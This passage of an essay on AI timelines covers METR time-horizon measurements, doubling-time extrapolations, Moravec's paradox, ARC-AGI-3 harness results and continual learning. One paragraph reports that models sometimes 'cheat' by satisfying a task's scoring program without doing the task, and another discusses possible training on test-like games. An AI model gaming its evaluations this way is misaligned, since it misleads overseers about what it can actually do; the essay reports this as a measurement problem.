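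For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the two horizons are about 12 hours and 70 minutes. That makes *k* about 0.6, which means the curve is very flat. The model's reliability falls slowly as tasks get longer, but it is well below 100% even on quite short ones.

A model with a 50% horizon of a given length may consistently succeed at some tasks of that length and consistently fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

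### From four minutes to a working week

The earlier figures in this table come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The three figures with ranges come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | — |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | — |
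| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 3.1 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | — |

The last row uses a new set of tasks and is the least certain. It comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026. The figure of a week comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information.

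METR has also revised its earlier numbers. In January 2026 it enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228, and in March it corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction cut the 50% horizons of some recent models by 10–20%, lowering Opus 4.6's from 14.5 hours to 12, and raised the 80% horizons slightly. This pattern would result if the old curves had been too flat. For Opus 4.5, the larger set and the correction together barely changed the 50% horizon, which was 4 hours 49 minutes on the old set, but they raised the 80% horizon from the 27 minutes reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* to 49 minutes.

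Estimates of the doubling time depend mostly on the starting year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the pace might have increased since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which came out before the March correction, gave 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The new doubling time, according to Faisal, is about 3.6 months. These differences become very large over a year:

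| Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 131 days | 7 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times |
| 89 days | 17 times |

*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post, plausibly attributes the speed-up after 2024 to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning from the low base that Ord described. The post predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of the compute budget. That slowdown has not appeared yet, since doubling every 3.6 months matches the post's estimate of about tenfold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the acceleration on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

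### Extrapolating to a month of work

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. If horizons double every *D* months, a model with a horizon of *h* hours is

*D* × log₂(167/*h*)

months away from a horizon of one month. The answer depends on the required reliability as well as on the doubling time:

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
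| 16 hours at 50% (Mythos Preview, early 2026) | 3.4 | 14 months: mid-2027 | 24 months: early 2028 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% (same model) | 5.75 | 23 months: early 2028 | 40 months: mid-2029 |
| 40 hours at 50% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 2.1 | 8 months: spring 2027 | 14 months: late 2027 |

METR did this calculation in 2025 and expected 50% horizons to reach a month between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). Every 50% date in the table is earlier. The first and last rows agree fairly well at the faster pace, although 16 hours is only a lower limit and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

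The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a particular date. It has seen no slowing that would justify an S-curve with a ceiling. But the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so a good fit can't rule out a later ceiling. Growth could also get faster if AI is speeding up AI research, as METR's November study of Anthropic suggests. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the study and its heavy redactions.

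A forecast based on this trend is not very sensitive to errors in the starting horizon. If the true horizon is half the measured one, the forecast date is later by one doubling, which is four to seven months. Proponents of short timelines can use this to answer the objection that METR tests mainly software work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A domain with a horizon 100 times shorter would be 6.6 doublings behind, which is about two years if horizons double every four months and four years if they double every seven. This answer assumes that horizons in other domains grow about as fast as in software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends in areas such as self-driving and computer use, but cautions that much of the data is less robust than METR's own.

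A month-long horizon would not mean that a model could replace an employee for a month. METR compares a model with a new hire or an outside contractor, who knows nothing about the project beyond the instructions. Someone who has worked on the project for years may do the same task much faster. METR also does not count a thousand hours of small, separate jobs as a long task. An example of a long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault and the person has to remember what they have already tried.

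### How far to trust the measurements

Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and even the larger set has only 31 that take eight hours or more. When a model solves most of these, little data is left to show where its curve falls below 50%. For Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval is more than ten times the lower end. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who insisted that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. According to a comment on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, Opus 4.5 succeeded about a quarter of the time on tasks of 2 to 4 hours but about half the time on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. A logistic curve can't represent such a pattern, though with so few tasks it may be chance.

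The human times are uncertain too. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for the small number of attempts on each task and for the people who failed. METR's averages leave out failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

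The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If all the horizons are wrong by the same factor, the trend line shifts up or down but keeps its slope. ErnestScribbler names one error that could change the slope, but he could not test for it without more of METR's data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones, and the true growth has been faster than the published trend.

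Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure, because a model can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task as intended. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review and rescore where necessary. The reviewers have to decide which shortcuts count as cheating, and their decisions can change the horizon a lot when a model's success rate falls slowly with task length. If a more lenient count raised Opus 4.6's success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 60%, and raised the odds of success by the same factor at other lengths, its 50% horizon would go from 12 hours to about 24. A constant amount of cheating would not affect the doubling time, but cheating that increased with each release could distort it.

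### Whether half the time is good enough

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks a 50% success rate is far too low a bar, since the main weakness of these systems is unreliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph only at that level, and that requiring 80% or 95% success would leave plenty of room for improvement on the existing tasks.

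The fitted curve for Opus 4.6 gives his point some support. The model's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, and extending the curve gives a 95% horizon of about five minutes and a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects higher reliability to follow the same trend with a delay.

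How useful a 50% success rate is depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose someone gives a task to a model, checks the result, and does the task themselves if the model has failed. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task, they spend on average 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 of the original time and save 40%. If checking takes half as long, they save no time. When a program can do the checking at almost no cost, the model can also retry the tasks it fails, but retrying doesn't help with the one-third of tasks that GPT-5 failed on every attempt.

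This makes Marcus's objection strongest for work that is hard to check or in which one mistake can do serious damage. It is weaker for programming and much of AI research, where people with short timelines expect the decisive progress.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR wrote its tasks so that a program could score them and a newcomer could understand them, which makes them unlike most real work. Witkin lists several differences, drawn from METR's own paper: no other agents are involved, few tasks require the model to conserve a limited resource, and mistakes are penalised in very few. Lee adds that in an ordinary workplace it is often unclear what needs doing, the goal changes along the way, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is any good. METR acknowledges these differences. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when reviewers judged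 the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

Naam estimates the gap from company data. He calculates an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI for real work inside the companies. Horizons projected from general benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. An expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, so the same task would have a shorter measured length. That explains some of the gap but still leaves a factor of three or four. A constant gap of 33 times would put horizons on real work five doublings behind, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months, but Naam argues that the gap is widening because real horizons are growing more slowly.

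The data that OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) published in November support him in one respect and the short side in another. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success has roughly doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. To compare this with METR's trend, we can treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw a logistic curve through each month's two success rates. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

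This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and the 80% points lie far outside the range of the data. If it is even approximately right, the two camps have been describing different parts of the same curve. OpenAI's agents are quickly getting better at long tasks that they sometimes complete, but the length of task they can complete reliably has hardly changed. Their success rate also varies with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

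METR has begun to test judgement more directly. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, carried out before the model's release, used five difficult tasks, including a race to train a small language model on a limited budget and a task that involves rating conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). Its November report also includes tasks of this sort. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models designed new evaluations for METR's own staff, who considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet newer models such as Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models a year earlier were "clearly below" it, so the bar must be lower than usefulness. These grades show improvement but are too coarse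 to give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Tests closer to paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money. The projects come from fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis, and the median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. The AI gets the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

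At that time the best models had 50% horizons of a few hours on METR's tasks. A model with a three-hour horizon, whose success rate fell as gradually with task length as that of Opus 4.6, would complete about 30% of METR-style tasks that take 11.5 hours. The large gap between 30% and the launch score of 2.5% suggests that a software horizon was a poor guide to freelance work in general, much of which requires the AI to produce and inspect images, video or three-dimensional models. But the launch score is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far better at long tasks.

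AI did much better on GDPval, which OpenAI introduced a month earlier. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as producing a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the AI's product with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, won or tied about 48% of the comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4.

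The two tests gave such different scores in the same autumn partly because GDPval's tasks are smaller and come with nearly all the necessary context. The model doesn't have to find out what the client wants or respond when the client changes their mind. GDPval also measures how often the AI's work is at least as good as the expert's, but not how bad the failures are. If one report in six contains a serious error, someone has to check all six. GDPval is good evidence that AI can produce many of the documents office workers write, but office workers also have to work out which documents are needed.

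Neither test measures whether AI makes people faster at their own jobs. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they already knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. It actually slowed them down by 19%, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also cites. The best models of the time had horizons of about an hour on METR's tasks, so evidently models with horizons that long could still give no practical benefit to people who knew their projects well.

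METR's follow-up, listed in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), suggested that AI sped developers up instead. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both intervals included no effect. METR didn't trust these estimates because the tools had become too popular for the experiment to work. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. Both choices removed cases in which AI probably helps a lot, so the true speed-up was likely larger than METR measured.

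## Why everyday abilities may be harder than expert ones

METR's first trial with developers showed that models could do an hour of difficult programming and still slow experts down. This fits a pattern roboticists noticed decades ago, that the abilities people admire in one another have often been easier to build into machines than the ones they take for granted. Erdil thinks the pattern still holds, which is a large part of why his timelines are long.

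### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in a 1988 book. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls that it surprised researchers. By 1965, computers were proving geometry theorems and solving calculus problems. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

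Moravec concluded that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting". He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and the common sense that goes with them.

His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They fail to appreciate the older skills because everybody has them.

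Moravec still expected robots that could replace people in every essential task after about 2050. He predicted that the first general-purpose robots would arrive between 2000 and 2010, and that they would clean bathrooms and cook meals with a computer that performed a billion operations a second. The hardware arrived roughly on time. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, put personal computers at over 100 million instructions a second in 1997, doubling every year, which implies a billion by about 2000. The robots did not arrive, so they evidently needed more than fast computers.

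### What evolution may have made costly to copy

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) develops this explanation further. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. If each firing counts as roughly one operation, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, similar to an Nvidia H100 chip. Over the first 30 years of life, or about a billion seconds, that comes to between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. Leading AI systems already use at least as much compute, and much more data. If the brain's methods of learning were no better than those of AI systems, these systems would already be superhuman. So the brain must have better methods, at least for some tasks.

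Erdil starts working out which tasks these are from the size of the genome, which holds a few hundred megabytes of information. Recording the strength of every synapse would take about 100 terabytes, so evolution can't have encoded people's skills in their genes. It could only shape the brain's structure, its way of learning and some basic instincts, and it will have done this best for abilities that are both very old and very important for survival. Seeing, hearing and moving meet both conditions, while algebra meets neither. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it when the rest of its species is bad at it. Erdil thinks this is why computers can exchange information so much faster than people.

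More time helps only if evolution still had a better design to find, and that is hard to check. Erdil takes AI's poor performance on some tasks as a sign that it did, but the argument is supposed to explain that same poor performance. He accepts that it isn't decisive evidence.

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) compares the speed of computers and people on different tasks. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation. On tasks such as those of Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, they were less than ten times faster. Erdil expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes over more everyday work, which would make AI workers expensive to run at first.

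The argument is much stronger for perception and movement than for planning. Interviewing Erdil in 2025, Patel objected that long-term planning is one of the main things that separate people from other animals. If so, it evolved recently and has had little time to be optimised, and by Moravec's reasoning AI should master it soon. Erdil replied that animals do pursue long-term goals, and that an AI with an animal's abilities might already be close to AGI. In his view, people surpassed other animals mainly because language and imitation gave them much better material to learn from. Patel doubted that a lion could switch to hunting lizards in the Sahara, but Erdil thought a person who had never seen anything relevant would do only slightly better.

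This disagreement matters for remote work, which requires planning but no dexterity. If Patel is right, the paradox is a reason to expect long timelines for automating plumbing and short ones for automating office work.

Erdil told Barnett in Epoch AI's March 2025 conversation that he knew of no measure of agency he could extrapolate, as people do with mathematics. His dates therefore also depend on a very wide estimate of how much useful computation evolution might have done. By the end of the decade, the largest training runs might reach 10³⁰ FLOP, about a million times his figure for a human brain. He gave about a 15% chance that this would be enough to match the brain.

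### The spread of ability among people

Nobody can measure directly how much evolution has optimised an ability. Erdil's main addition to Moravec's argument is to infer it from how much people differ in that ability, with smaller differences suggesting more optimisation. No one has a metabolism ten times as efficient as another person's, because that would have mattered too much for survival, but one mathematician may easily be ten times as productive as another.

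His best example is chess. A middling club player is rated about 1200 and a world champion about 2800. Computers needed roughly 100,000 times more compute, as well as better software, to get from one level to the other. The champion's brain is not 100,000 times larger than the club player's and doesn't use 100,000 times the energy, so evolution can't have done much to optimise brains for chess.

Moravec's history of computer chess gives a similar figure. Programs went from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could search grew by a factor of ten million. If that growth was spread evenly over the ratings, Erdil's 1,600 points required about six orders of magnitude more search.

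People differ far less at handling objects. Most people can do all of Barnett's examples, which were using a fork, writing with a pencil and assembling IKEA furniture. He suspected that those who are slow with furniture are often just tired of it. We judge how difficult something is by looking at other people, so we easily mistake a rare ability for one that is hard to build into a machine.

Erdil acknowledges that spread is an imperfect signal. Almost all adults are equally good at tic-tac-toe, but only because the game is too simple for anyone to be better, and a computer can play it perfectly. People also handle objects every day, while few study chess. Erdil therefore recommends comparing people with equal amounts of training and treating the result as one clue among several.

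The narrow spread in people's everyday abilities also means that slow progress at them is only weak evidence that the remaining wait is long. Where people are all about equally good, a machine may be worse than nearly everyone until shortly before it is better than nearly everyone. Chess programs, by contrast, took decades to go from the level of weak human players to that of the best, so people could watch them approach it.

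### What wages pay for

The paradox affects timelines only if the economy depends mainly on the abilities that are hard for AI to copy. Mathematicians earn more than clerks because they are scarce, but employers pay for far more hours of clerical work. Barnett, whose timelines are much shorter than Erdil's, agreed with him on this. He found Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses" misleading because he expected most of AI's value to come from huge numbers of systems doing ordinary tasks.

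Jobs also look simpler from outside than they are. Patel suggested in his interview that some people are paid to book flights. Erdil answered that travel agents spend only a small part of their time booking flights, so automating that task would not automate the job.

One objection is that pay understates the value of researchers, because most of the benefit of a discovery goes to other people. Erdil knew this argument and didn't find it very plausible. But wages are certainly a poor guide if the research makes the next AI system better.

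In December 2024, Erdil used the paradox to predict that AI would first automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novels, music and digital art, and much of what senior managers do. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because their work requires dexterity. Working in person would not by itself protect teachers and pharmacists, whose jobs require little dexterity. AI has since advanced in mathematics and software about as he predicted, while robots still succeed mostly at narrower jobs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports one example, robots sorting parts in Mercedes-Benz factories.

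### Whether the paradox is real

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to spread slowly like other technologies, thinks researchers have been repeating Moravec's paradox even though nobody has tested it. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he writes that a test would require taking a fair sample of tasks, rating how hard each one is for people and for AI, and comparing the ratings. Researchers instead think of tasks that interest them. They ignore thousands that are easy for both people and AI, such as judging how bright an image is, and others that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they will fit the paradox even if tasks in general do not.

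This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law, but it weakens forecasts about jobs less, because employers select tasks in much the same way. They don't hire people to do what a computer does almost for free, or what nobody can do. The work left to people would therefore be easy for people and hard for machines whether AI took it over next year or in 2060. Only the evolutionary explanation gives a reason to expect the later date.

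Narayanan rejects that explanation too, and his best evidence is computer vision. Sight is as old and as important for survival as almost any ability, and researchers used to cite it as an example of the paradox. Around 2012, deep learning suddenly made object recognition much better. Most of the scientific ideas had existed since the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but nobody had thought of running them on graphics chips. Hearing is ancient as well, and Moravec reported in 1998 that machines were suddenly recognising speech.

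Erdil can reply that vision did come late. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't outline the cats in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. They still have trouble with vision, which was involved in most of the wrong answers leading models gave to Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions. So the history of vision supports the order in which Moravec expected computers to gain abilities. It also shows that computers can go from nearly hopeless to useful at an evolutionarily old ability within a few years, with little warning.

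Narayanan suspects that the real explanation is feedback. AI became superhuman at chess because it could play millions of games and learn the result of each, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and find out which ones are good. Feedback would explain AI's skill at mathematics and programming without appealing to evolution, and it fits what is known about verifiable rewards. Telling the two explanations apart requires a task that calls for everyday abilities but where reliable feedback is easy to get. An unfamiliar video game comes close, because the player has to explore, notice what works and change plans, and a program can keep score.

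### The test of unfamiliar games

In 2025, Erdil said this kind of evidence would change his mind. He told Barnett that rapid progress at Pokémon games would impress him more than growth in AI companies' revenue, especially if the models had seen no walkthroughs. Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize with Erdil, set a stricter test in the interview with Patel, in which a model would have to finish an arbitrary Steam game released after its training ended, with no tutorials and no earlier version that people had discussed online.

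Erdil chose games because of a gap between what models could explain and what they did. The Claude model that spent days in Mount Moon, an early cave in *Pokémon Red*, had been trained on plenty of guides to the game and could probably have told a stuck player how to get out. Barnett had similar trouble with Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, which got stuck in loops on pages where a chatbot could have explained which button to press.

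Colin Fraser's file puzzles showed the gap in tasks that take only a few steps. Besides the puzzle in which the password had to be in the last file, he gave models one in which it was hidden at random in one of ten files. Finding the password earned $3, and opening a file cost $1. A search takes 5.5 files on average and so loses an average of $2.50, so the right choice is not to play. The models usually started opening files anyway. The task is too short for a model to lose track of what it is doing, so Erdil concluded that weak common sense was a separate problem from poor memory over long sessions.

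By the summer of 2026, models were much better at games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of the game Claude had failed to beat, using only the images on the screen. The web is full of guides to that game too, so this mainly shows that models have become better at acting on what they know. OpenAI's other example is closer to Erdil's test, because the same model beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and Besiroglu's version of the test rules out sequels.

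### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

ARC-AGI-3 is a more careful test of the same ability. The ARC Prize Foundation set up a small studio to invent 135 puzzle games and keeps 110 of them private (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Each game uses a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and gets no instructions, not even the goal. The games involve objects, simple geometry and simple physics, but no words, numbers or familiar symbols. To make sure two games really differed, the designers checked whether one short program could solve both.

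The score depends on how quickly a player learns. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)²,

with a cap to limit the credit for being faster than people. An AI that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero.

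In March 2026, the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This is the kind of sudden improvement Erdil had asked to see. The results also count against his 2025 guess that agency would probably not be the next domain AI would master.

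ARC Prize often notes that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that everybody can. A game qualified if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games. People evidently differ much more at this than at using a fork. By Erdil's signal, ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests something that evolution optimised only moderately, so AI success on it is weaker evidence about the abilities he considers hardest.

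### Why a second harness gave 99.9%

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down anything it will need for later moves. The second, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's memory features, which keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it gets too long. With this harness, Astra scored 99.9%.

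OpenAI had shown in July that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning between moves and condensing the history roughly tripled its score. Under the official harness of the time, the model lost that reasoning after every move and had to work the game out again from a record of its actions and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the model lost the oldest part of it too.

| Model and reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history condensed |
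|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none (private games) | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high (private games) | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum (private games) | 62.7% | 98.6% |

News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, and says that TNW's earlier coverage got this wrong.

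People with short timelines can reasonably use the higher figure to compare Astra with a person, because human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago and the adapter adds no hints about the games. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games. On this reading, much of what looked like a missing ability was a fault in the software around the model, and engineers fixed it within months.

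Not every harness is a fair test. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, and one harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In that case, people had supplied much of the strategy. Two other teams, one at Nvidia and one that develops the open-source toolkit Strands Agents, have since got Opus 5 through every level with their own harnesses. The Strands Agents team reports a score of 99.95%.

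People who expect long timelines have good reasons to stress the standard result. In that run, Astra had to decide for itself what to write down, and it lost more than a third of the score. Choosing what to remember is an everyday ability too, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do it. The games also leave out most of what Moravec had in mind. The model receives each screen as text, nothing moves while it thinks, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and says its games lack the complexity of the real world. The adapter run was also expensive, costing about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per attempt plus a small bonus for each game they finished.

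Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with the first two ARC-AGI tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned it. Making the private games unlike the public ones reduces the problem but can't remove it. If training on similar games explains much of the rise, that would support Narayanan's view that AI improves wherever feedback is easy to get. It would also mean that companies can train some everyday abilities about as quickly as they trained mathematics, provided they can build an environment that scores the AI's performance.

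In 2025, Erdil said that progress at unfamiliar games would impress him more than almost anything else. He now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by the end of 2027, yet his median for full automation is still 2040. That is consistent with his belief that solving one problem reveals others. But if success at games brings his date forward by only a few years, the test was less decisive than he made it sound.

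## Learning on the job

Many people with long timelines think the most important ability models still lack is continual learning, which means making lasting improvements from experience after deployment without losing earlier abilities. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra lost more than a third of its score when it had to decide for itself what to write down between moves. An employee makes such decisions for months, and usually gets better at the job as a result.

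### Where a model can keep what it learns

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of this ability, describes all such learning with one update rule:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = *U*(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *s* for anything the harness stores outside them, and *e* for the new experience. *U* is whatever procedure turns experience into changes. A system can therefore learn by changing its weights, its stored material, or both. Developers have several methods to choose from:

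| Method | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Only the text in the context window | Disappears when the session ends |
| Stored notes | A file that the harness copies into later sessions | Anything the notes omit is gone |
| Retrieval | A database that the model can search | The model has to look for the right thing |
| Adapters | A small set of extra weights beside the frozen ones | Too small for large changes in skill |
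| Periodic retraining | The main weights, in a separate training run | Slow, expensive, and can damage earlier abilities |

People disagree about which of these count as learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* uses a stricter definition, under which a model learns only when its weights change. Under that definition, a chatbot that looks up a user's details in a database is like the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. *Continual Learning Exam* also counts notes and retrieval if they improve later work. The broader definition is more useful for forecasting because an employer cares whether the work improves, not where the learning is stored.

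The most popular kind of adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a matrix of weights *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the model runs with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, they together contain 320,000, about 0.3% as many. A company could easily keep a separate adapter for every customer. But Transformer notes that adapters suit small updates and can't handle larger changes in skill.

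### Why new training erases old skills

In a neural network, the same weights contribute to many tasks, so a change that improves performance on one can worsen it on another. Researchers demonstrated this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989, and it still occurs in large language models.

Training a model on a new task can make it forget an old one, even if it has only two weights. Suppose a model computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Its first task is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, and it learns *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1. Its second task is to answer 3 when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0. Training on the second task alone raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ at 1, because *x*₂ is 0. The model now gets the second task right but answers 4 instead of 2 on the first.

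The weights *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −1 would have solved both tasks, and training on a mixture of the two would have found them. So the model had enough room for both skills. It lost the first because the error on the second task contains no information about the first. More generally, if η is the size of a training step, one step on a new task changes the error on an old one by about

−η × (gradient of the old error · gradient of the new error).

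When the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and the old error goes up.

The usual remedies are to mix old examples in with the new ones, penalise changes to the weights that old tasks depend on, or freeze the old weights and add new ones. A reader of an article in Transformer pointed out that developers can continue training an existing model with some old data mixed in. The article therefore exaggerates when it says that they have to retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. They still need a separate training run and a well-chosen mixture of data, whereas an employee can pick something up in the course of ordinary work.

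People forget too, but gradually. One explanation is that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of cells that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Several of the methods proposed for AI copy this arrangement.

### Patel's case for a longer wait

Patel (2025) had spent over a hundred hours by June of that year trying to get models to help with his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post. He rated them 5 out of 10 at these short, text-in, text-out tasks. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small details about what he and his audience liked, but he had no way to give a model lasting feedback about such details.

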